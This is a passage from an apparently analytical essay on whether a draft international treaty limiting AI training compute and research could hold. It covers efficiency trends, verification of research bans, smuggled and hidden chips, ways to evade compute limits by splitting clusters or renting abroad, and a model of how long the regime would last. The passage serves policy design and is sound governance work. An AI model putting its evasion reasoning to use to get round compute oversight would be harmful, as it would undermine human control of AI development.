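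The spread to cheaper machines would not stop at once either. Small models could keep learning from existing large ones, up to some limit. According to Epoch AI's essay, it is doubtful that a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could have the same broad abilities. But a gaming card with 32 gigabytes of memory can hold about 60 billion weights at 4 bits each, so a trillion-weight teacher would be only about 17 times larger than a student that fits on the card. The limit may therefore help prevent dangerous models from running on phones but do little to prevent them from running on desktop computers.

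## Would limits on chips and research slow the efficiency gains?

Every measured rate of efficiency gain comes from a period when developers could buy more chips each year and study or publish almost anything. A regime like the one in the draft treaty would end both freedoms. If the gains depended on those freedoms, the compute needed for a given capability would fall more slowly under the regime, and the regime's thresholds would stay useful for longer.

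### Gains that grow with scale

A scale-invariant innovation saves about the same share of compute in a small training run as in a large one, while a scale-dependent innovation saves a larger share as the run gets bigger. Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, who tried to explain the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, think scale-dependent innovations produced most of it.

The compute saved by changing the optimiser, the rule for adjusting a model's weights during training, seems to be scale-invariant. Switching from SGD to the newer Adam saved less than half the compute, and the saving hardly changed with the size of the model.

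The transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM, the design it replaced, is scale-dependent. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. In the MIT experiments, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly high prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

The gap widens because the transformer's error falls faster as compute grows. Suppose the part of the error that training can remove is proportional to 1/C^p for the old design and 1/C^q for the new one, where C is training compute and q is larger than p. The new design can then match an old model trained with C FLOP while using less compute by a factor of

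f(C) = k × C^(1 − p/q)

where k is a constant. If p and q are equal, the exponent is zero and the saving is the same at every scale.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, the transformer cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352, a better balance between weights and data cuts it by 3.7, and the scale-invariant improvements together cut it by 2.6. The combined reduction is about 3,360x.

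The switch to the transformer can't be repeated. Without the two scale-dependent changes, the remaining 2.6x over eleven years works out to only 9% a year. The total also falls short of 22,000x by a factor of 6.5, but even if scale-invariant improvements account for that whole gap, all such improvements together amount to about 1.3x a year.

Past rates of efficiency gain can therefore mislead. In one of the paper's examples, developers train mixture-of-experts transformers with more compute every year. The efficiency of these models relative to LSTMs grows 63% a year, but they remain just twice as efficient as ordinary transformers. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, could slow algorithmic progress substantially.

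*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that compute also explains most of the improvement in the leading models. The compute behind them grew almost 5,000-fold, while improvements shared across the industry raised efficiency 7.5-fold. But technical progress had its largest effects below the frontier, where followers are catching up. A freeze on compute might therefore hold back the leaders more than the followers.

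The MIT result depends on very small models, with at most 29 million weights. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho describes the method as "heroically extrapolating" across five orders of magnitude. He also points out that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* gives some idea of what a developer with a small, fixed compute budget could still gain. At 10^19 FLOP, 2025 data was 12 times as efficient as 2019 data, and the newer model design was 3.7 times as efficient as the older one. Together they improved efficiency by about 1.57x a year. But most of the datasets were selected from the same web crawl, and developers can't keep improving a fixed collection forever.

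Both this figure and the 1.3x cover only pre-training. Distillation and reinforcement learning would raise both figures, and a limit on the size of training runs would restrict those methods less than it would restrict pre-training.

### Does finding an innovation take a lot of compute?

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, a University of Chicago study, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) used published results to sort innovations in much the same way. They estimated that the transformer cut compute needs by 20x to 50x and mixture-of-experts designs by 7x to 11x, both mainly at large scale. Innovations that helped at any scale saved much less. Layer normalisation, for example, which keeps the numbers inside a model within a steady range, cut compute needs by about 1.7x.

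They then tested several innovations on two small language models. Two of these change attention, the step in which a transformer relates each token to the others. Sparse attention skips some of the comparisons, and multi-query attention shares intermediate results to save memory. Rotary embeddings encode each token's position in the text, and FlashAttention organises the same attention calculation to suit the chip's memory. In the table, a figure above 1 means the innovation saved compute.

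| Innovation | 50 million weights | 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | 0.52x | 0.96x |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67x | 0.93x |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| Rotary embeddings | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| Layer normalisation, rotary embeddings and FlashAttention together | 3.48x | 1.80x |

The two attention changes made the smaller model worse and left the larger one about as efficient as before. A researcher who could test only on the smaller model might have discarded both. However, the combined gain in the last row almost halved when the model doubled in size, so these supposedly compute-independent innovations may depend on scale too. The two models are too close in size to show whether they do.

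Henry Josephson, a member of the team, drew a stronger conclusion in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025). He wrote that the largest advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate, and that compute-dependent innovations account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. Hardware controls would therefore slow progress by making breakthroughs harder to find and confirm, though smaller improvements would continue.

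The study supports the claim about validation better than the claim about development. Sanderson and colleagues classify an innovation by the scale at which it produces gains, and they accept that researchers often find compute-dependent innovations in smaller experiments.

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might accelerate its own development, objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. He noted that progress had not slowed even though fewer runs worldwide were at the frontier. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s. If useful experiments need that many chips, the draft treaty could slow research considerably, because it would confine experiments of that size to monitored sites.

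### What a compute cap would have stopped

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute it took to develop 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the FLOP used in the original paper's experiments and worked out the speed of the hardware.

The experiments behind the transformer took 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, which together were less than a tenth as fast as one H100. At full speed, one H100 could repeat all the experiments in about 11 hours. Finding the most valuable scale-dependent innovation of the period therefore took little compute, though its largest benefits appeared much later.

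Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no computation. They were faster ways of getting the same result, so researchers could test them without training whole models. Some still needed many chips. ZeRO, for example, a method for sharing the memory burden of training, used hardware equivalent to about fifty H100s.

Barnett then asked which innovations researchers could still have developed under two hypothetical caps. One limited total operations to the amount used to train GPT-2, and the other limited hardware to eight H100s, half of what the draft treaty would leave unregistered. About half of the innovations would still have been possible under either cap. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically unless they are very tight.

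The estimates leave out failed experiments and most of the later work that confirmed an innovation at scale, so developing the innovations took more compute than estimated. They also count every innovation equally, though half of the innovations may provide much more or much less than half of the benefit. On the other hand, researchers under a cap would use compute more sparingly and might turn to ideas that need less of it.

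DeepSeek is an example of the efficiency that a chip shortage can encourage. It trained V3 in 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a less powerful chip than the H100, while Meta used 30.8 million H100-hours for the comparable Llama 3.1 405B. But even V3's training run would take sixteen H800s about 20 years.

A cap might also restrict future research more than it would have restricted past research. Among innovations that needed substantial computation, the FLOP used grew about 2.5x a year. If that continued, the median would reach 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s by 2028. Part of this growth may reflect how many chips researchers had, so it is unclear how many they needed.

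These findings are compatible with the MIT results. Under a cap on compute, researchers could still discover many of the innovations, but nobody could use them at the scale where they save the most compute. The cap would probably reduce the yearly efficiency gain to well below the working estimate of 10x, without ending it.

### What a research ban would cover

Scher and colleagues do not expect hardware limits to be enough, so their draft treaty restricts research as well. It covers four kinds of work:

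- methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, or much cheaper to train
- ways to train advanced AI outside monitored sites or to evade the compute thresholds
- better manufacturing of AI chips
- faster or more efficient chip designs

An international office would classify each restricted activity as either controlled, meaning governments must monitor it, or prohibited. Countries could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research, or help others do it. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities.

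The boundary between banned and permitted research would be hard to draw. A method for training a medical model on less data may work just as well for a general one. Data is a particular problem because choosing and writing better training text may account for much of the recent progress. A ban would miss this large source of gains unless it also covered people who filter web pages or write practice problems for a living.

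Scher and colleagues call research restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea". They hope the restrictions would do negligible damage outside AI, but accept that those within AI may have to be fairly broad. They estimate that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Officials would have to decide which of these people's projects could continue and which results they could share. A ban on publishing would hurt scientists outside the big companies more, because they depend on open papers to check and build on each other's work.

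The closest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone creates it, even in a private company. The courts have not settled whether this is constitutional. A 1979 case might have reached the Supreme Court, but the government dropped it.

### Could anyone verify the ban?

Inspectors can't count ideas the way they count chips, so the draft relies on how few people can do this research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom probably only hundreds are critical. American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted topics or were working on related ones, and would track where they worked. Auditors would work inside high-risk organisations, such as former AI companies.

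The draft also encourages people to report violations. It voids confidentiality agreements that would stop them, forbids retaliation, and requires member countries to offer whistleblowers and their families asylum or similar protection. After a credible report, inspectors could demand access to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. But the treaty's Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus. Its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block a visit to its own sites.

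Interviews and informants fit a breach-resistant regime well, but the plan's reporting and review rules do not. Researchers would have to report accidental discoveries to the authorities, and the international office would review controlled research. An intruder who broke into the resulting files would get a collection of the most useful ways to train AI with less compute.

Companies' existing secrets pose the same risk. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds that developers differ by up to 61x in the compute they need for the same capability. If the best methods leaked, the least efficient developer could in principle gain the equivalent of almost two years of progress, assuming efficiency improves 10x a year, even if all new research had stopped.

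Government programmes would be the hardest to check. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett argues that countries unwilling to let inspectors into military data centres may also refuse to open classified research programmes. Even if a country had no such programme, its rivals could not be sure of that. Researchers could also move to a country that refuses to cooperate. But Barnett thinks a government would find it hard to recruit top researchers in secret, because there are so few of them and colleagues might notice that they had gone.

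A small project would be easier to hide. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice a large effort with many researchers and chips, but they concede that a few people with ordinary computers could work on a different approach to AI. The ban would be better at stopping routine work at large companies, whose staff mostly want legal jobs and public recognition. Stopping that work would still matter, because it produces many small improvements. The ban would offer much less protection against a rare discovery on the scale of the transformer, which needed only one machine.

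### If AI does the research

All of these checks assume that people do the research. Barnett warns that restrictions on human researchers will be much less effective if AI systems can do it instead. A government could run a secret programme with a few trusted staff, which would leave fewer people to interview and fewer who might talk. Barnett also considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, so a ban after a burst of automated research would not restore the old compute requirements.

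Google DeepMind has given differing accounts of how much AI is speeding up its progress. In October 2026 the company reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, and the company's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

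Both statements could be true. If improvements are getting harder to find, AI might be contributing a lot just to keep progress steady. The October report has the advantage of measurements, while the interview gives an executive's judgement, though a more recent one.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out when AI progress would keep accelerating without any more people or compute. That is close to the situation a regime would create. Suppose a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency has two effects:

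- It changes the yearly amount of new improvement by s% directly, because earlier discoveries make later ones easier or harder.
- It raises the capability of AI models by c%, and each 1% of extra capability increases the yearly amount of new improvement by r%.

Progress accelerates by itself if

s + r × c > 1

Otherwise AI still helps, but the growth rate does not keep rising unless developers add people or chips.

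Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the gain at 9% per point since the launch of coding agents, which is not yet enough, but they see signs that it is rising. They stress that both the data and the model are very uncertain.

Limited compute could be the main constraint on efficiency gains. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. Automated researchers would need chips to run on as well as chips for their experiments, and a regime could limit both.

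Ho also expects compute to be a strong constraint, and after reviewing the evidence he thinks a runaway acceleration is less likely than he did before. He still sees a roughly 15% chance that efficiency would improve 100,000-fold within a year if AI automated the research. A gain that large would reduce a 10^26 FLOP training run to 10^21 FLOP, which sixteen H100s could complete in about 17 hours.

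Better data might be a way around the constraint. *pretraining progress is mostly data* includes a suggestion from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that automated researchers could make much of this progress by trial and error, training models on different datasets and comparing the results. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that data shortages would slow an AI-driven acceleration but not stop it.

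The draft treaty would let existing models keep running, on the assumption that they can't do much to speed up the creation of superintelligence. If Kavukcuoglu is right about AI's contribution, that assumption no longer holds for the strongest models. Inspectors would then have to check what the models in large data centres were working on, and Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how hard that would be.

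## How many chips are already outside any control?

A treaty could track every new chip from the factory and still miss the ones companies had already sold. Those older chips matter because there are millions of them, and many will probably work for years.

### Size and growth

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI chips had passed the equivalent of 15 million H100s, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put sales up to the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. Only 12 to 16 million of those were probably running by then, depending on whether new chips take six months or three to install. The rest were on their way to data centres or waiting to be switched on. A regime would have to find those too, and it couldn't detect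 chips in a warehouse by their power use because they draw none.

The world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3x a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Growth was fastest in 2023, just after the launch of ChatGPT. Epoch AI reports that the capacity added each quarter grew roughly sixfold that year and has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024.

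These figures allow a rough estimate of the stock at the end of 2026. It tripled in 2025, so buyers added about 13 million H100-equivalents that year. If they added 2.5 times as many in 2026, the total is now around 53 million. That seems plausible given the size of recent orders. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

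The start date of a control regime therefore matters a great deal. Buyers probably acquired more computing capacity in 2026 than in all earlier years combined, and anyone enforcing a treaty signed now would have to find those chips after they had been sold.

All these totals are uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* bases its estimates on revenue, prices and media reports because chip companies rarely publish exact sales. The true numbers could easily be 1.5 times higher or lower. The estimates cover dedicated AI chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, but not gaming cards, and they don't subtract chips that owners have retired.

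### Who owns the chips

Most of the stock of AI chips belongs to a few companies that could hardly hide it. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the stock at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone owned about a quarter of the total. All five companies are American, so a single government could order them to declare their chips.

Chinese companies owned just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. In October 2026, Epoch AI used customs and production data to estimate that about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 had ended up in China, and 72% in the United States. The higher Chinese figure may include some smuggled chips, because customs officers can record a server's arrival even when its export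 was illegal. The two estimates also use different methods and cover different periods.

Knowing who owns a chip is different from knowing where it is. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* had used satellite images, permits and other public evidence to cover 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. The largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. A government that could demand companies' records should be able to locate a much larger share of the total.

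### What a small hidden share could do

Inspectors who found 99.9% of the world's AI chips would have done extremely well, but the missing 0.1% could still train a very large model. The computation that a group of chips can perform is

FLOP = N × 10^15 × u × T

where N is the number of H100-equivalents, u is the share of their rated speed that they achieve, and T is the time in seconds. A value of 40% for u is realistic for a well-run training project, and a year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds.

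Sixteen H100s therefore deliver 16 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7, or about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, in a year. They would need five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, where the draft treaty's ban starts. Scher and colleagues estimate two years because they assume faster 8-bit arithmetic.

If 0.1% of 20 million H100-equivalents stayed hidden and their owner gathered those 20,000 chips in one place, they would perform 8 × 10^18 FLOP per second and finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in about five months. If the stock were 53 million, 0.1% of it would finish the same run in less than two months.

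Gathering the chips in one place risks detection, because 20,000 H100s draw about 25 megawatts even before cooling. If left in groups of sixteen, they would form 1,250 clusters that a satellite could not find. Each cluster would need at least five years to train a forbidden model, but it could run a copied model all day or reach the treaty's fine-tuning limit of 10^23 FLOP in six months. Someone could also spread a single training run over many small sites, with some loss of efficiency.

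### Smuggled chips

American export controls give some idea of how well a government can track chips after they are sold. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Scher and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million H100s. If 450,000 smuggled chips were all as fast as an H100 and worked together, they could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about six days. In practice, the chips are a mix of models and belong to many buyers.

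Nobody can count smuggled goods directly, so these estimates rest on indictments, press reports and gaps in trade statistics. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The difference would buy about 100,000 H100s at 2025 prices. This gap is very large, though countries' trade figures often disagree for reasons unrelated to smuggling.

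Universities are another route. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the research group C4ADS, uses Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to trace how restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users. This is mildly encouraging for a control regime, since even illegal purchases can leave a paper trail that outsiders can follow.

Chinese companies can also use advanced chips without importing them, by renting time on servers in other countries. American rules generally allow this, according to Epoch AI. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled and remotely rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

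Rented chips are much easier for a regime to deal with, because they sit in commercial data centres that the host country can inspect. But the line between rented and smuggled chips isn't always clear. Megaspeed, officially a Singaporean company, has spent at least $4.6 billion on Nvidia servers, according to Grunewald, and its customers include Alibaba. American authorities have been investigating whether it also smuggled chips into China.

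Smuggled chips have escaped American control, but China could still find many of them if it wanted to. Anyone who uses thousands of chips needs a building, staff and a large electricity supply, which Chinese officials can check far more easily than American officials can. China would also have to convince the United States that it had declared them all. Barnett points out that smuggled chips may not appear in the financial and supply-chain records that investigators would normally use, so American officials would have little to compare China's declaration with.

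Epoch AI doubts that smuggling provides the millions of chips China would need to come close to the big American companies in computing power, but a secret training project needs only tens of thousands.

### Small firms, armed forces and uncooperative states

Owners outside the top five held 29% of the stock at the end of 2025, or about 6 million H100-equivalents. Much of this belonged to other large companies, such as xAI, and most of the rest is probably in ordinary commercial use. A regime would still have to deal with a very large number of owners. If 1% of the total stock of 20 million were in groups of sixteen, there would be 12,500 such groups.

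Scher and colleagues assume that cluster sizes follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few huge clusters hold most of the chips and many small clusters hold the rest. If so, a government could register most chips within days but would need much longer to register most clusters.

Armed forces are harder to deal with because they have the money for large clusters and legal reasons to keep inspectors out. Barnett warns that states may refuse to include chips in sensitive military data centres. They might also stockpile chips if they expected a ban. Scher and colleagues put the price of an H100 at about $31,000, so the 20,000 chips in the example would cost around $625 million, which many governments could afford. There is no reliable public count of military AI chips.

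As with secret research programmes, a state with no hidden cluster would still have to convince its rivals that it had none. Barnett sees sensitive military sites as a particular obstacle to this.

Some countries might refuse to join. If 72% of AI computing power has gone to the United States and 10% to China, about 18% has gone to everyone else, or 3.6 million of 20 million H100-equivalents. A country with 1% of that 3.6 million would have 36,000, enough for a 10^26 FLOP training run in less than three months. Barnett thinks pressure or the threat of force might contain a few such states, but tracking could become infeasible if they held enough hardware.

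### Gaming cards

Gaming graphics cards can do the same arithmetic as data-centre chips. Nvidia's RTX 5090 performs about 210 trillion 16-bit operations per second, roughly a fifth as many as an H100, but at 2025 prices it offered more than twice as much computation per dollar. AI companies still prefer data-centre chips because they have more memory and exchange data much faster, which large models need.

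One RTX 5090 working at 40% of its rated speed performs about 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP in a year. It would need almost four years to reach the draft treaty's monitoring threshold and nearly 400 years to reach its ban threshold. A single card is therefore no use for training a large model, though it can run a small one.

Together, however, the cards provide substantial computing power. Shops and computer makers sell tens of millions of separate graphics cards a year, most of them slower than the RTX 5090. Ten million cards with a tenth of an H100's speed would add up to a million H100-equivalents, spread over ten million homes and offices. No government could realistically collect them, and Scher and colleagues don't propose to. Under their timetable, even a single H100 would never have to be registered.

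Someone who bought many cards and put them in one room would be easier to catch under the treaty's rules. Forty RTX 5090s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory between them, the draft's limit for an unregistered cluster, although together they are only as fast as eight or nine H100s. The memory rule therefore restricts gaming cards more tightly than the speed rule does. But inspectors would have to know about the room, and forty separate purchases of a popular gaming product would attract little attention.

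### Finding chips after their sale

Scher and colleagues describe how governments could find existing chips, starting with the largest clusters. The times to reach 10^24 FLOP in the table use their faster assumption about chip speed. The last column lists the methods they consider very useful to a country searching its own territory.

| Size of cluster, in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Deadline for registration | Most useful methods |
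|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Owners' reports, sales records, inspections, satellites, interviews |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Owners' reports, sales records, inspections, interviews |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Owners' reports, inspections, interviews, buying chips back, stings, watching the black market |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Owners' reports, buying chips back, stings, watching the black market |
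| 1 | 32 years | Never | None |

The deadlines closely follow the times in the second column, so authorities would reach each cluster around when it could complete a forbidden training run. The schedule works much less well against fine-tuning, because a cluster of sixteen chips running at the same speed reaches the fine-tuning limit in 73 days, long before the two-year deadline.

Officials would start by comparing several years of sales records with what owners had declared, because nearly every chip passed through a few manufacturers and server companies, such as Dell, Supermicro and Lenovo. Scher and colleagues expect even classified programmes to have bought most of their chips through traceable channels. For checks between countries, they suggest that inspectors sample the records rather than examine all of them.

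Electricity use can reveal a large cluster that never appeared in the records. An H100 draws 700 watts, so a big data centre full of them needs transmission lines that satellites can see. Satellites could also see the lines being buried, which would take a long time. Inspectors would visit sites with unusual electricity demand, including aluminium smelters, in case someone had converted one into a secret data centre. They would immediately recognise the server racks and cooling equipment inside.

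Informants matter most for sites that inspectors have no other reason to suspect. A large data centre needs researchers, operators, air-conditioning technicians and suppliers, and any of them might talk. Scher and colleagues argue that countries would sign such a treaty only if many people were worried about AI, so some of those workers would probably want to report a violation. This argument is weaker for a small military team chosen for its loyalty.

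For small clusters, police could pose as buyers or sellers of illegal chips. Governments could also pay owners to hand chips over, or let them keep ownership and offer cheap electricity at a monitored site. The proposal includes buying broken chips so that nobody repairs them for secret use and owners can't report working chips as scrapped.

Most of these methods would still work after a break-in. Sales records are on networked computers, but the manufacturer, the server company, the shipper and the customs office each keep their own. An intruder who altered one set would create a mismatch with the others, like the one between Malaysia's and China's records. Tracking chips accurately enough would still be very hard. To keep the hidden stock below 20,000 H100-equivalents, authorities would have had to account for 99.9% of all chips at the end of 2025, and would have to account for about 99.96%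 a year later.

New chips will be easier to track because manufacturers can build in safeguards such as location checks before selling them. Chips already in use lack firmware (built-in software) that reports their location. Scher and colleagues suggest adding it through updates that also include security patches owners want. But owners could decline the update and keep using the chip, and those with something to hide would be the most likely to do so. A determined state could probably defeat the tracking even on updated chips.

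### Do the chips wear out?

There is little evidence on how long AI chips last. Epoch AI writes that they generally last several years, that the exact figure is controversial, and that many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in use. Some last much longer. The V100, which Puri used to test small models, is a 2017 design that buyers can still get second-hand.

Meta's technical report on Llama 3 gives a rough idea of failure rates under heavy use. During 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, the company recorded 419 unexpected interruptions and traced almost 60% of them to the chips or their memory. If each of those faults had destroyed a chip, about 10% of the chips would have failed in a year at that rate. The real loss was probably smaller, because technicians can clear many faults by restarting or repairing the machine, but older chips might fail more often.

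If 10% of the chips in a hidden stock failed each year, 59% would still work after five years and 35% after ten. The 20,000 chips in the earlier example would shrink to about 7,000 in a decade, and a 10^26 FLOP training run would then take fourteen months instead of five. These failures would slow the owner down, but a control regime that might have to last for decades could hardly rely on them.

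Spare parts might extend the chips' lives. Scher and colleagues want governments to watch the repair trade because it could return broken chips to use. A secret owner could also fix servers with parts from dead ones, or keep some machines in reserve. Fans, power supplies and cables are ordinary products that a regime could not easily withhold. The hardest parts to replace are probably the chips' own memory and the fast links between chips, which few companies make. It is unclear how long a large cluster could run without replacements for these parts.

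### How fast does an ageing stock lose its value?

A commercial owner may replace a chip long before it breaks. According to Epoch AI, AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so after five years the same money buys 3.7 times as much computing power. An old chip competing with new ones therefore loses roughly a quarter of its value every year.

This comparison would matter less if new chips were restricted, because a secret owner could not simply buy a better one. Old chips might even become more valuable. According to Epoch AI, the hourly price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026 because supply was tight, even though the chips were getting older.

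When the largest companies upgrade, they can sell their old chips to second-hand buyers who are much harder to track. Barnett expects AI hardware to spread more widely unless governments intervene. About 6.7 million H100-equivalents date from before 2025. They are only an eighth of the estimated stock at the end of 2026, but they are the most likely to come up for sale soon, so they would be a good place for a buyback scheme to start.

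What matters most for a regime is which models the remaining chips can train. If a fraction f of the chips fails each year and better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of g each year, the useful capacity of a hidden stock after t years is

V(t) = V0 × (1 − f)^t × g^t

where V0 is its capacity at the start. With 10% failures, the stock loses value only if g is below 1.11, meaning that efficiency improves by less than 11% a year. At the working estimate of 10x a year, the same ageing chips would become nine times as useful every year. Even if a ban on research and large training runs cut the rate to 1.3x, their useful capacity would still grow by 17% a year.

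## How long would such a regime hold, and can it be tightened?

How long a regime lasts depends mainly on how much computing power stays hidden from it and how quickly better methods reduce the amount a dangerous model needs. A simple formula combining the two leaves a lot out, but it gives a rough idea of which improvements would extend the regime by years and which by months.

### A simple model

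Suppose that on the day the regime begins, the first dangerous model would take C0 FLOP to train and nobody has trained it yet. If compute needs fall by a factor of g each year, the model needs C0 / g^t FLOP after t years. Once that figure has fallen to U, the FLOP that hidden hardware can perform in a year, the hidden hardware can train the model within a year. The regime therefore holds for

t = ln(C0 / U) / ln g

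years. Nobody knows C0. The table assumes 10^27 FLOP, ten times California's threshold, and chips that run at 40% of their rated speed, so that sixteen H100s perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. The results are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Hidden H100s | g = 1.5 | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 10 | g = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 21 years | 7.7 years | 4.7 years | 3.7 years | 2.8 years |
| 1,000 | 11 years | 4.0 years | 2.4 years | 1.9 years | 1.5 years |
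| 10,000 | 5.1 years | 1.9 years | 1.2 years | 0.9 years | 0.7 years |

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave clusters of up to sixteen H100s unregistered, so the first row shows about the best it could achieve, even if inspectors found everything else. If owners linked several such clusters, a lower row would apply. The working estimate for recent years is g = 10, while the g = 1.5 case assumes that limits on research and large training runs work very well.

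The formula gives the date when a year-long training run could start, so the model itself might arrive up to a year later. The results are not very sensitive to errors in C0. If the dangerous model needed ten times as much compute, the regime would last one more year at g = 10 and about two more at g = 3.

### Finding chips or slowing research

Halving the hidden stock makes the regime last longer by ln 2 / ln g years, which is the time it takes for compute needs to halve. At g = 10, that is 3.6 months. Finding more than 98% of 1,000 hidden chips, leaving sixteen, would add 1.8 years. If inspectors found none of the 1,000 but the regime reduced g from 10 to 3, it would last 2.1 years longer, and reducing g to 1.5 would add almost nine years.

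Slowing the efficiency gains therefore matters more than finding every chip, but finding chips becomes more valuable once the gains have slowed. At g = 1.5, reducing the hidden stock from 1,000 chips to sixteen lets the regime hold ten years longer. Barnett writes that governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months, though a research ban is much harder to verify than a count of chips.

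All of this assumes that nobody has the dangerous model yet. If a company trains one and its weights leak, hidden hardware only has to run it, and the hold time is zero whatever the values of g and U. The hold time is also zero if someone can make a released model dangerous with less than 2 × 10^23 FLOP of retraining, because sixteen H100s can do that much computation within a year.

### Lowering the thresholds

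A regime can respond to more efficient training methods by lowering its limits on training compute. If efficiency improved 10x a year, the draft treaty would have to lower the threshold for its ban from 10^24 FLOP to 10^23 after one year and 10^22 after two. If the threshold stayed at 10^24, a dangerous model that first needed 10^27 FLOP could be trained below it after three years at 10x a year, or about six at 3x. Inspectors could still refuse permission for the run, but they would have to recognise the danger from the plans.

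How long a regime holds also depends on the compute threshold at which its ban begins. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four of them set a numerical threshold, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, the lowest threshold would hold three years longer than the highest.

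Several proposals say who could lower the limits. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) would let an international agency lower them to compensate for better algorithms. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets the head of the treaty's technical body change the thresholds immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it, so the United States or China could block a permanent reduction.

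*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a panel of experts meet regularly to revise the threshold. The panel would use broad tests of ability, and could adjust the threshold whenever a model reached a given score with less compute than the previous best. The paper recommends a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise. The margin would also have to be large because g is so uncertain. If the panel assumed gains of 3x a year when the true rate was 10x, the threshold would be about eleven times too high after two years.

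Lower thresholds also cover many more developers. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 81 models will have exceeded 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 165 will have exceeded 10^25. Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP would roughly double the number of models covered. The forecast assumes that developers keep scaling up, which a ban would prevent. But it doesn't extend down to 10^22 FLOP, where a training run costs about $28,000 at $4 per chip-hour. Many university departments and small companies could afford that, so a ban at that level would cover them too.

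A lower training threshold also does nothing about hidden chips, because it binds only the sites that inspectors can see.

### Registering smaller clusters

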